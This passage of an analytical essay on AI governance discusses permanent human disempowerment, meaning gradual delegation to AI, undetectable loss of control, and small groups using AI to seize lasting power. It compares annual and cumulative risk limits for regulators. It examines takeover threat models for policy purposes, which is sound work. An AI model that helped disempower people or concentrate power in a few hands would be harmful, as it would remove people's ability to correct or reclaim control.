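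After permanent disempowerment, people could not correct bad rule. Suppose a self-governing society has a 1% chance each year of falling under bad rule and, once there, a 10% chance each year of recovering. In the long run, it spends about 9% of its time under bad rule. Another society cannot correct its rulers, but they have only a 0.1% chance each year of turning bad. After about 95 years, the second society is more likely than the first to be badly ruled. After 1,000 years, its chance of being badly ruled is 63%. The argument weakens if the rulers' reliability improves quickly enough, but people who had lost control could do nothing to make it improve.

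Consent can justify giving up control when people can later take it back. A vote every ten years on whether to keep an AI administration would protect people, provided that a vote against it could still take effect. Permanent disempowerment by definition removes the option to take back control, including for people who are not yet born.

In a gradual process, people may also never consent to the outcome. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes this process as people delegating tasks to AI one local, often rational decision at a time. A patient who prefers an AI doctor and a company that prefers an AI accountant both make reasonable choices, but nobody asks either of them about the combined effect of millions of such choices. If AI systems also shape what people read and whom they confide in, later approval is poor evidence that people would have agreed beforehand.

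### No agreed moment of loss

Sceptics can ask whether humanity has ever been in control, since it has no central authority or stated objectives and its direction emerges from billions of separate choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* accepts this description and defines control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. By that standard, humanity has partial control now, since it has outlawed slavery and banned some weapons.

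Observers could easily disagree about when the capacity defined here has gone. One might say it remains because elections still take place, while another might say it has gone because the winners follow AI advice on every question. The requirement that no realistic way back remains also depends on what counts as realistic. Greaves's case of a secret dictatorship shows that people might not notice the loss for years.

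A yearly probability is an awkward measure when disempowerment comes from gradually growing dependence. Suppose the dependence will become irreversible in some year from 11 to 30, with each year equally likely. The annual risk is zero for the first ten years and 5% in year 11. If the dependence is still reversible when those years begin, the risk is 10% in year 21 and 100% in year 30. A regulator who waited for the annual risk to exceed a limit would do nothing during the first ten years, when the dependence was easiest to undo.

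It would be better to estimate how much each decision adds to the chance of eventual loss of control. If 20 large transfers of authority each add one percentage point, together they create a 20% risk, even though control might not disappear in the year of any of them. A regulator could limit the total risk added by the whole series and count each decision toward that limit. The amounts would be guesses, so a limit on warning signs may still be the more practical rule for a slow process. An annual limit makes more sense for an abrupt takeover, which has a date and a cause.

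### Rule by a small group

A small group of people might use AI to take permanent control. Every ruler so far, even in totalitarian states, has needed many people to carry out orders and staff the security forces. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence restrains governments, because soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. AI could do their work and also predict and prevent protests.

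Whether rule by a dozen people counts as permanent disempowerment depends on who "humanity" is. The rulers would still steer the future, but nearly everyone else would have lost any say in it. It would be strange for a definition to exclude this case because a few people remained in charge.

The European definition of loss of control excludes a takeover by a group using AI, because the group can still direct, modify and shut down its models. The group's power depends on the models following its instructions, so better methods for making AI follow instructions could make this kind of takeover easier, even though they would reduce the risk of a takeover by AI. The code covers the danger only through its broader references to concentration of power and democratic processes.

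The candidate criteria also lead to different conclusions about a group that permanently rules nearly everyone else. If a regulator treats every permanent loss of control as equivalent to extinction, the group's rule is as bad as everyone's death, even if it governs mildly. If the regulator weights outcomes by lost value, the result depends on the character of the rulers and their successors, which nobody can predict over centuries. A criterion based on the right to self-government leads to the clearest conclusion, because the group has taken that right from nearly everyone, however well they live.

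A limit on warning signs works only if it specifies who must be able to turn off the security system. A requirement that "people" can turn it off is met even if only a dictator can. A better test would cover whether courts, a legislature or the public could stop the system against the government's wishes, and how many people would have to cooperate before the government could use force. If that number fell from 500,000 to 500, a regulator would have a warning long before anyone seized power. But regulators normally answer to the government, the body they would have to restrain.
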